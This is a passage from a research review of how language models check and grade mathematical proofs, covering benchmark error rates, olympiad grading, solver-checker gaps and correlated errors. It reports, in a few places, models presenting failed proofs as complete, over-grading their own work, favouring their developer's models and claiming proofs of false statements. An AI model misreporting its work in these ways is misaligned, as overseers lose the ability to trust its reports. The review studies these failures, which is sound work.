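where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with z(50%) = 0. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, d′ is 0.80 + 0.62 = 1.42. For Claude Opus 4.8 it is 1.80 − 0.31 = 1.49, and for gpt-oss-120b it is 1.38. A coin flip has a d′ of 0. On this measure the three models tell good proofs from bad about equally well, and Claude's low score comes from its leniency. If it became strict enough to make its two rates equal, both would be about 77%, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

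Nobody has tested the assumption of normal distributions for these models. But there is evidence that a model's strictness can change with the prompt. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave several checkers the same olympiad-level proofs with three different prompts. The prompt that required a strict step-by-step evaluation made the models reject correct proofs, and it reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of TPR and TNR, by 27.3%. A stricter prompt might improve Claude's score, but it could also make Claude too strict.

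Some of the leniency may also reflect a reasonable view of what makes a proof valid. The scoring rules count a proof as correct only if the experts found no error of either kind, but under the annotation rules, recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. A checker that accepts a proof with a slip in notation because the argument is sound therefore loses credit. The larger the share of proofs scored as invalid that have only recoverable errors, the more the low TNRs reflect this choice of standard.

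### Proving skill and judging skill

ProverBench and VerifierBench contain different problems, so one half may happen to suit a particular model better. Kong and colleagues therefore ran a matched test on 31 problems and 91 proofs of those problems, and compared how well each model proved the theorems with how well it judged the proofs. Proving skill had a correlation of 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.492 with accepting valid ones and 0.214 with balanced F1. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.)

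The better provers thus tended to reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. A checker that only became stricter would show the same pattern, with a higher TNR and a lower TPR. If the better provers were mainly better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, they should have accepted at least as many valid proofs as the weaker provers did. Kong and colleagues similarly suggest that strong provers penalise minor issues.

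These correlations are uncertain. With eleven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the first one does. The weak link with balanced F1 also depends on which models and proofs are included. Across the full benchmark, undergraduate proving scores have a correlation of 0.57 with the balanced F1 of the verdicts, which rises to 0.86 without Claude Opus 4.8. But the correlation between proving scores and d′ is about −0.1. The weakest provers in the table are very lenient, which lowers their balanced F1, although they seem to tell good proofs from bad about as well as most of the other models.

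Other studies disagree about how closely the two skills go together. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that problem-solving ability correlates strongly with balanced accuracy in judging solutions, though the pattern changes with problem difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses short formal proofs instead of prose. Of four leading models compared there, Claude Opus 4.5 was the worst at writing proofs and the best at checking them.

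Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often use a faulty inference in a proof but reject the same inference when they see it on its own. So models can be better at judging a single explicit step than at writing one correctly. To certify a whole prose proof, they must also identify which steps need that scrutiny.

### Which errors the checkers miss

Kong and colleagues sorted three sets of proofs by kind of error: GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs, the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a checker, and the 251 that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted.

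| Kind of error | GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted | Flawed proofs Intern-S2 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim or misread problem | 41 (44%) | 11 (10%) | 34 (14%) |
| Unsupported assumption or misapplied theorem | 12 (13%) | 1 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Faulty reasoning | 26 (28%) | 74 (66%) | 152 (61%) |
| Incomplete argument or wrong cross-reference | 2 (2%) | 25 (22%) | 59 (24%) |
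| Other | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) |

GPT-5.5-xhigh most often failed to prove a theorem because it misjudged whether the statement was true or what it had to show (27 of 94 failures). As a checker, it never accepted a proof with that fault. Only 2 of its failures came from leaving an argument incomplete or citing the wrong step, but as a checker it missed these faults in 25 proofs by other models or by itself. The study concludes that a model that can avoid an error may still fail to notice it when checking a proof.

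The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they depend on which errors the 888 proofs contain. An attempt to refute a true theorem is probably easy to reject, so selecting uncertain cases would have removed most such attempts. The two checkers' missed errors also have nearly the same distribution, although Intern-S2 is a far weaker prover and missed more than twice as many. The distribution may depend more on the collection of proofs than on which errors GPT-5.5-xhigh in particular has trouble detecting.

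The raw counts are more informative because both models judged the same collection. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed 51 unjustified logical leaps and 14 incomplete arguments, while Intern-S2 missed 100 and 45, respectively. GPT-5.5-xhigh did only slightly better on wrong cross-references, missing 11 to Intern-S2's 14. This category covers proofs that cite the wrong earlier step for a mathematically correct statement, so about a tenth of GPT-5.5-xhigh's wrong acceptances were proofs with a fault that an editor could fix.

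An unjustified leap is a more serious problem, since the checker has to decide whether it could fill the gap. Naik and colleagues describe two ways checkers get this wrong. Some repeat the flawed reasoning and approve it, while others invent the missing justification and accept the proof as if its author had supplied it. To address the second error, they prompted the checker to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was not trivial.

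GPT-5.5-xhigh also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. In a typical case, it rejected a valid argument about stability for using a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern-S2 wrongly rejected only 17. In total, GPT-5.5-xhigh misjudged 207 of the 888 proofs, so about 77% of its verdicts were right. The 51 missed leaps and 94 overly strict rejections make up 70% of its mistakes, so most of them concern how much a proof has to spell out.

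### How far the comparison reaches

GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 64.5 for proving and 64.9 for judging, but the scores are on different scales, so they don't show that it does both equally well. Its error rates as a checker better indicate how reliable its judgements are. It succeeded on 48.9% of the qualifying-exam problems. If it judged a set of proofs of which that share were valid, about 74% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. For Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 40.0%, the same calculation gives only 51%. A model may do worse than this on its own proofs. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, describes models as poor judges of their own proofs but competent judges of other models' proofs, and AdvancedMathBench doesn't separate the two cases.

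The proving scores are themselves verdicts by the study's own automatic checker, with its eight runs per proof. On 94 proofs that its training did not include, this checker reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, with a TPR of 79.4% and a TNR of 85.0%. It also receives a reference solution to each problem, while the eleven models had to judge the proofs without one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard formula for correcting scores from an imperfect judge:

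true share = (reported share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Correcting for these error rates raises GPT-5.5-xhigh's 64.5 to about 77 and its 48.9 to about 53, but it also turns gpt-oss-120b's 2.2 into −20, which is impossible. A checker that wrongly accepted 15% of invalid proofs would have accepted far more than 2.2% of that model's attempts, even if none was valid. The error rates on the 94 proofs therefore can't apply to every model's output, presumably because those proofs were unusually hard to judge. GPT-5.5-xhigh's true success rate could be ten points or more above the reported one, but the correction doesn't give a reliable estimate.

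The proving scores also changed between versions of the study. An earlier abstract by Kong and colleagues, still in circulation, describes 296 problems and gives GPT-5.5-xhigh proving scores of 75.8 and 66.1, compared with 64.5 and 48.9 in the later version. The best judging score was 65.1 in both versions. Anyone who compared proving and judging scores directly would have concluded from the earlier figures that proving was easier.

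The proofs were chosen because Intern-S2 disagreed with itself about them, which probably lowers the judging scores, and Intern-S2's most of all. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 87% of a set of proofs of university textbook problems, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5-xhigh on VerifierBench. The gap could have other causes, since GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the textbook proofs, and its mistakes may be easier to spot. The selection could also make VerifierBench easier in one respect, because a flawed proof that Intern-S2 accepted every time would tend to be left out. Errors that reliably fool a checker may therefore be rarer in the benchmark than in ordinary use.

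All eleven models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and provers have improved since. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% in a single run at its highest setting, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) tested much easier material and reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without an error, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made some errors.

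There is less evidence on newer checkers. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of the flaws in 30 proofs from machine learning papers. Reviewers had found a flaw in 17 of them and described the other 13 as correct. If one proof is picked at random from each group, the probability that the model rated the flawed one as worse is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Under the same normal assumption as before, GPT-5.5-xhigh's d′ of 1.42 on VerifierBench corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The two sets of proofs differ too much for a fair comparison, and 30 proofs is a small sample, but the newer model's result gives no sign that checking has improved along with proving.

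## Grading olympiad proofs

Mathematical olympiads gave researchers an early way to measure how well models check proofs. The organisers already have a correct solution to each problem, and graders give each proof a whole-number score, usually from 0 to 7. Unlike the yes-or-no verdicts of AdvancedMathBench, this score shows how much of a proof is right.

### The first human grades

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model attempted each problem four times, and two experts graded every attempt. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less. The models presented nearly every attempt as a full solution.

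Three models then graded the same proofs, given a correct solution and a marking scheme. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave itself 19.5. It also ranked the models in the wrong order, giving its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, which scored 1.2 with the experts. Across the eleven models, the correlation between o3-mini's totals and the experts' totals was only 0.18. For o4-mini the correlation was 0.65, but o4-mini favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its developer.

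Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected 5,062 model-written proofs of contest problems, and human judges marked each one correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time. Two humans who judged the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. The weakest checkers still did badly. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

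Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's older models, small set of problems and harder task of assigning points. Errors in the human verdicts also limit how high a checker can score. If two judges err independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so an agreement rate of 90.4% implies p ≈ 5%. A perfect checker would therefore agree with a single judge only about 95% of the time.

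Provers have become much better since then. The best score in the 2025 study was 30%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO.

### ProofBench and its marking schemes

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied what a model needs to score proofs well. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 problems from six contests. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reference solution into a marking scheme. Experts graded the proofs with these schemes but also gave credit for valid alternative methods. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

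One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. The marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case and 2 for showing that two related polynomials are missing the same power of x. It gives 2 more for deducing that a third polynomial is missing two consecutive powers, and the last 2 for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct. A proof with a flaw in that last part can score at most 5.

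Six models graded the proofs with different combinations of this material. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the model's score and the experts'.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
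| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The experts' scores average about 2.4, so a grader that gave every proof 0 would have an error of 2.4. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger errors than that when they had neither document. On a separate set of 72 proofs by two small models, where most proofs were worth 0, giving every proof 0 would have produced an error of about 0.85. On that set, o3 had an error of 1.76 with neither document and 0.49 with both.

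The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did, partly because it showed how the experts, who had used the same scheme, divided up the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a freshly generated scheme, its error was 1.16, about halfway between 1.33 with the reference solution alone and 0.96 with the experts' scheme. About half of the scheme's benefit therefore came from its being the one the experts used.

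### What a reference solution supplies

A reference solution helps the checker fill gaps in a prose proof because it gives one complete argument from the assumptions to the conclusion. The checker can identify the hard step, look for it in the proof, and compare intermediate results. It still has to judge proofs that take a different approach, but it no longer has to work out all the mathematics itself.

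In one ProofBench case, a proof by o3 relied on an inequality that fails for some values. o3 graded the proof as essentially correct, with 7 points, when it didn't have the reference solution and marking scheme, but found the error and gave 1 point when it did. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most and found that 80% had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error.

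They also argue that a model grades worse when it can't solve the problem. On problems where o3 scored at most 2 points as a prover, it over-scored proofs by 1.4 points on average when grading without the extra material. This fits the idea that filling gaps takes proving skill, but the evidence is weak. Most proofs of problems that o3 can't solve are bad, and a proof worth 0 can only be over-scored. A better test would compare o3's scores for equally bad proofs of problems it can and can't solve.

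In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, a reference solution made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8. One likely reason is that one serious error is enough to reject a proof in a yes-or-no verdict, while a score also depends on how far the proof got. Another is that many of the problems are public, so the models may have known the solutions.

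### Choosing one proof out of sixteen

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median score, which brings the error down to 0.93. It still differs from the experts by more than one point on about 23% of proofs, and its scores are too high about as often as they are too low. Some of the proofs it scores too high follow the structure of the marking scheme but have a false central claim. Some of those it scores too low start badly, then start again and succeed.

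To test whether such a grader is useful, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each grader being compared then chose one proof per problem. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a checker that only answers yes or no. A human who always chose the best proof would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the yes-or-no checker and the best possible choices.

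A yes-or-no checker can't choose well between two proofs it accepts or two it rejects. ProofGrader's finer scale explains only part of its lead, since a 0–7 grader without the reference solution and marking scheme also chose much worse proofs than ProofGrader did.

Choosing the best proof is a ranking task, which is easier than certifying that a proof is valid. Suppose three proofs deserve 1, 3 and 5 points, and a grader gives them 3, 5 and 7. The ranking is correct, but an incomplete proof gets full marks. The human average of 4.62 also shows that for some of the 29 problems, none of the 16 proofs was complete. A selector still returns a proof for those problems, when a certifier should reject all 16.

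A model can improve its results by ranking its own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then chose one. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by verdicts or scores raised this to about 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. ProofGrader beat pairwise comparison in Ma and colleagues' test, perhaps because a marking scheme gives each score a fixed standard.

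Ranking models by their average scores is easier still, because errors on individual proofs partly cancel out. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for different models correlate at 0.93 to 0.96 with the experts' averages. But if a grader's typical error is 1.3 points per proof and the errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is typically off by only about 0.24 points. A high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence that the grade for any one proof is accurate. Luong and colleagues still used human grades for their main results on proofs, and they released IMO-GradingBench, 1,000 human-graded solutions, so that others could test graders on single proofs.

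### Proofs with planted errors

To make the proofs harder to grade, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct reference solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. The errors, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, were meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 proofs, and then 20 models graded them.

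The study uses seven measures, including mean absolute error and bias, the average amount by which a model's scores exceed the experts'. Its main measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ counts the proofs that get i points from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the count expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one.

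The table shows some of the results from having each model grade every proof 16 times and taking its most frequent score. "With help" means the model had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Grader | QWK with help | Bias with help | QWK without | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.42 | −1.35 |
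| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 0.29 | +2.08 | 0.02 | −3.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | +3.04 | 0.25 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

Two experts agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.76. The best model result was 0.69, from averaging DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 16 scores per proof. With only 48 proofs, that difference could be due to chance. The gap is clearer in mean absolute error, where the experts differed from each other by 0.62 points on average and the best models were off by about 1.2. Without help, no model exceeded a QWK of 0.53. Even with help, GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B and two small models built for grading, both called Prometheus, had almost no agreement with the experts. GPT-4o did little better than a grader that gives every proof full marks.

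Help made several of the weaker models worse, whereas in ProofBench it improved all six. With help, GPT-4o's error fell from 3.0 to 2.2 points in ProofBench but rose from 2.1 to 3.1 here. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small models treat the marking scheme as a checklist and award points for text that resembles it. The way the team made the proofs probably adds to this, because planting one error in a reference solution leaves it almost unchanged, so a grader that relies on resemblance will accept it.

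Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated it. Their pipeline, TROJAN, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, its marking scheme and a target score for each part. The model plants errors to match those scores, then criticises and revises its work until it has accepted the proof twice in a row or completed five rounds. Experts checked 50 of the resulting proofs, and their grades were within one point of the target for 83%. These proofs were somewhat easier to grade than the handmade ones, with a QWK about 0.07 higher. Training on them raised the QWK of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 0.02 to 0.35 on proofs from the same pipeline. DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a checker alongside the prover.

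The study also proposes a grading method, MABGrader, that needs no training. For each score from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case it can for that score. The same model then rates how fair each case is. After rating each case once, it uses its remaining ratings on cases that have rated well so far or that it has rarely rated. The formula for choosing these cases comes from research on "multi-armed bandits", the problem of deciding which of several slot machines to keep playing.

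Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader raises QWK by an average of 26.4% across four models, compared with running ProofGrader's prompt 16 times on each. QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5. It stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best grader of the four, so the method improved the weaker graders without raising the best result. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and marking scheme, which new research doesn't have.

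### The same models as provers and graders

For a few models, the table compares the score humans gave their USAMO proofs with the score each model gave itself. The last column shows how many of the points withheld by humans each model gave itself, on net.

| Model | USAMO | Human score | Own score | Withheld points given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2025 | 2% | 46% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 4% | 44% | 42% |
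| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | 38% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% | 59% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 74% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 95% | 96% | 12% |

Better provers overestimated their own scores by less, from 44 percentage points for o3-mini to about 1 for GPT-5.4. But a model that scores 95% can overestimate its score by at most 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a far better prover than o3-mini had been a year earlier, but it was as lenient towards its own mistakes, giving itself a similar share of the points it should have lost.

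Grades for other models' proofs partly avoid this problem. Humans and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, while Claude itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. GPT-5.4, the strongest prover, was again the best grader, but Gemini was a worse grader than Claude despite being a much better prover.

These comparisons cover six problems a year, and a total can be right because errors on individual proofs cancel out. For 2026, the human graders reviewed grades that models had already assigned, which may have pulled their scores towards the models'. GPT-5.4 could solve nearly every problem it graded, so its accuracy doesn't show that grading is easier than proving.

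o3's results on ProofBench are more informative, because it averaged only about 2.9 points out of 7 as a prover. It graded proofs of those problems to within about one point on average, but only with a solution and a marking scheme. On its own, its error was 1.7 points. For o3, then, grading a proof well was much easier than writing one when somebody else had already solved the problem.

Olympiad graders can also assume that the statement to be proved is true. In one test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, models were asked to prove false statements made by altering results from recent research papers. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, claimed to prove about 62% of them, and GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28%.

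## Pairing solvers with checkers: do models make the same mistakes?

When models graded their own olympiad proofs, most gave themselves more points than human graders did. They may favour their own work, or they may miss the same mistakes in anyone's work. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by varying which model solves a problem and which checks the solution. Most of these experiments use problems with a known final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, so that a program can score thousands of verdicts. The model that answers the problem is called the *solver* and takes the place of the prover.

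### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how much a checker improves a solver's results by filtering its answers. They define the *generation–verification gap* between a solver f and a checker g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the solver's average accuracy, û_g is the score the checker gives each answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest version, w is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

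Suppose a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A solver calculates her pay five times, getting the correct answer, $10, three times and $6 and $8 once each. The checker accepts two of the correct answers and the $8. Accuracy rises from 3/5 among all the answers to 2/3 among the accepted answers, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a *relative* gap, which divides the improvement by the largest one possible. The largest possible improvement here is 40 points, so the relative gap is about 17%.

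They tested models of several sizes on school mathematics, using models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. With some checking methods, the relative gap then grew by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The table shows the absolute gap, in percentage points, when Qwen-2 models of four sizes checked their own and each other's answers. Sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

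| Solver | 0.5B checker | 1.5B checker | 7B checker | 72B checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Checking by the largest model added 21.6 points to the smallest model's accuracy but only 2.3 to its own. Song and colleagues attribute this to a better solver's errors being harder to detect. A better solver also makes fewer errors, so it has less to gain from checking, and the absolute gain in accuracy can't separate the two effects.

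The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The 72B model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, since checking only requires looking for repeated numbers, but a model benefits from this only if it can do the check reliably.

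Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Single attempts became more accurate, but a large batch of attempts became less likely to include a correct answer. This may be because the model rejected rare correct answers, so training converged on mistakes it had accepted as correct.

### Errors by strong solvers

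*Variation in Verification* measures separately the two error rates that the gap combines. The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and checkers on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Checkers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

That rate depended much more on which model had made the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the drop. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of it, since an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong solver.

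One problem asks for the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. The answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B's solution stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, then counted that case as even. Qwen2.5-72B, as the checker, detected the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both people choose 2 but was otherwise consistent, and it gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had found the correct answer when checking Llama's.

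Weak and medium solvers therefore gain most from a checker. On one set of fairly easy math problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For a strong solver, GPT-4o was hardly a better filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest and hardest problems.

Checkers accept more correct answers on easy problems partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard probability problem, GPT-4o rejected the correct answer, 1/3, because it had calculated 1/5.

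### Checking within and across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared three arrangements: a model checks its own answers, those of another model in its family (such as a larger Qwen3 model), or those of a model from a different family. They tested 37 models on 9 benchmarks and measured the *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

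Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a is the solver's accuracy, then

precision = (a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR))

The checker in the earlier balanced F1 example accepted 36 valid proofs and 36 invalid ones, so its precision is 50%. Since 40% of all the proofs were valid, its verifier gain is 10 points.

Verifier gain is meant to predict how much a solver improves when it keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. It predicted this well in a test of 144 solver–checker pairs with up to ten attempts per problem. The prediction assumes that the solver has some chance of solving every problem, which may often be false for hard theorems. If a solver always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, a perfect checker has a verifier gain of 50 points, but further attempts don't solve any more problems.

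Models gained least from checking their own work, somewhat more when a model from the same family checked it, and most when a model from another family did. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. They also accepted more of their own family's mistakes than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer of other families' mistakes. Later training in reasoning similarly reduced Qwen models' gain from self-checking and increased their gain from checking across families.

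Self-checking adds little partly because strong models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the errors it can find, a second check adds little.

Solver strength also confounds the comparison. When a strong model checks its own solutions, there are few errors to remove, and those are hard to detect. When it checks other families, the average includes many weak solvers. Some of the advantage of checking across families may therefore come from the solvers being weaker rather than different.

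The study also measured how similar two models' solutions were. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and across families the verifier gain fell as similarity rose. This is better evidence that resemblance matters, though similar models may also have similar abilities. The family labels are also imperfect. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some pairs counted as cross-family have much in common.

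### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

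Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

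The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much of the models' agreement on wrong answers is peculiar to language models. Some wrong options are tempting to everyone, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. Errors in the answer key also raise the measured agreement, especially between accurate models, which would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Shared mistakes directly weaken a checker that solves the problem and compares answers, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Let e be the share of the solver's errors that fall on problems the checker also gets wrong, and s the share of those on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

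TNR = 1 − e × s

Suppose a checker grades a solver's answers by comparing them with its own, and is also wrong on half the problems the solver gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 33% of the time when both are wrong, the checker rejects 83% of the solver's wrong answers, but this falls to 70% if they match 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues scored models in this way, using another model's answers as the key. As expected, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

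*Variation in Verification* describes an extreme case with three-option logic questions. If the checker always gets the hardest ones wrong, it never accepts a correct answer, so its TPR is 0. When the solver is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option about half the time. The checker rejects the solver's answer the other half of the time, so its TNR is 50%. The mean of the two rates is 25%, below the 50% that a coin flip would score.

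Shared mistakes also limit how much voting can help. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

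### Missing one's own mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook an error because it appears in their own words. Tsui inserted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The *blind spot* is the proportion by which the model's success falls when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own reply) / (success after the same error in the user's message)

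A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without the added word.

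Most checkers avoid this problem because they receive the solution in a new conversation as somebody else's text. But that helps much less with errors the model actually made. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, also reports that the checker often missed subtle flaws when the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls. The developers then made the checking stage more independent.

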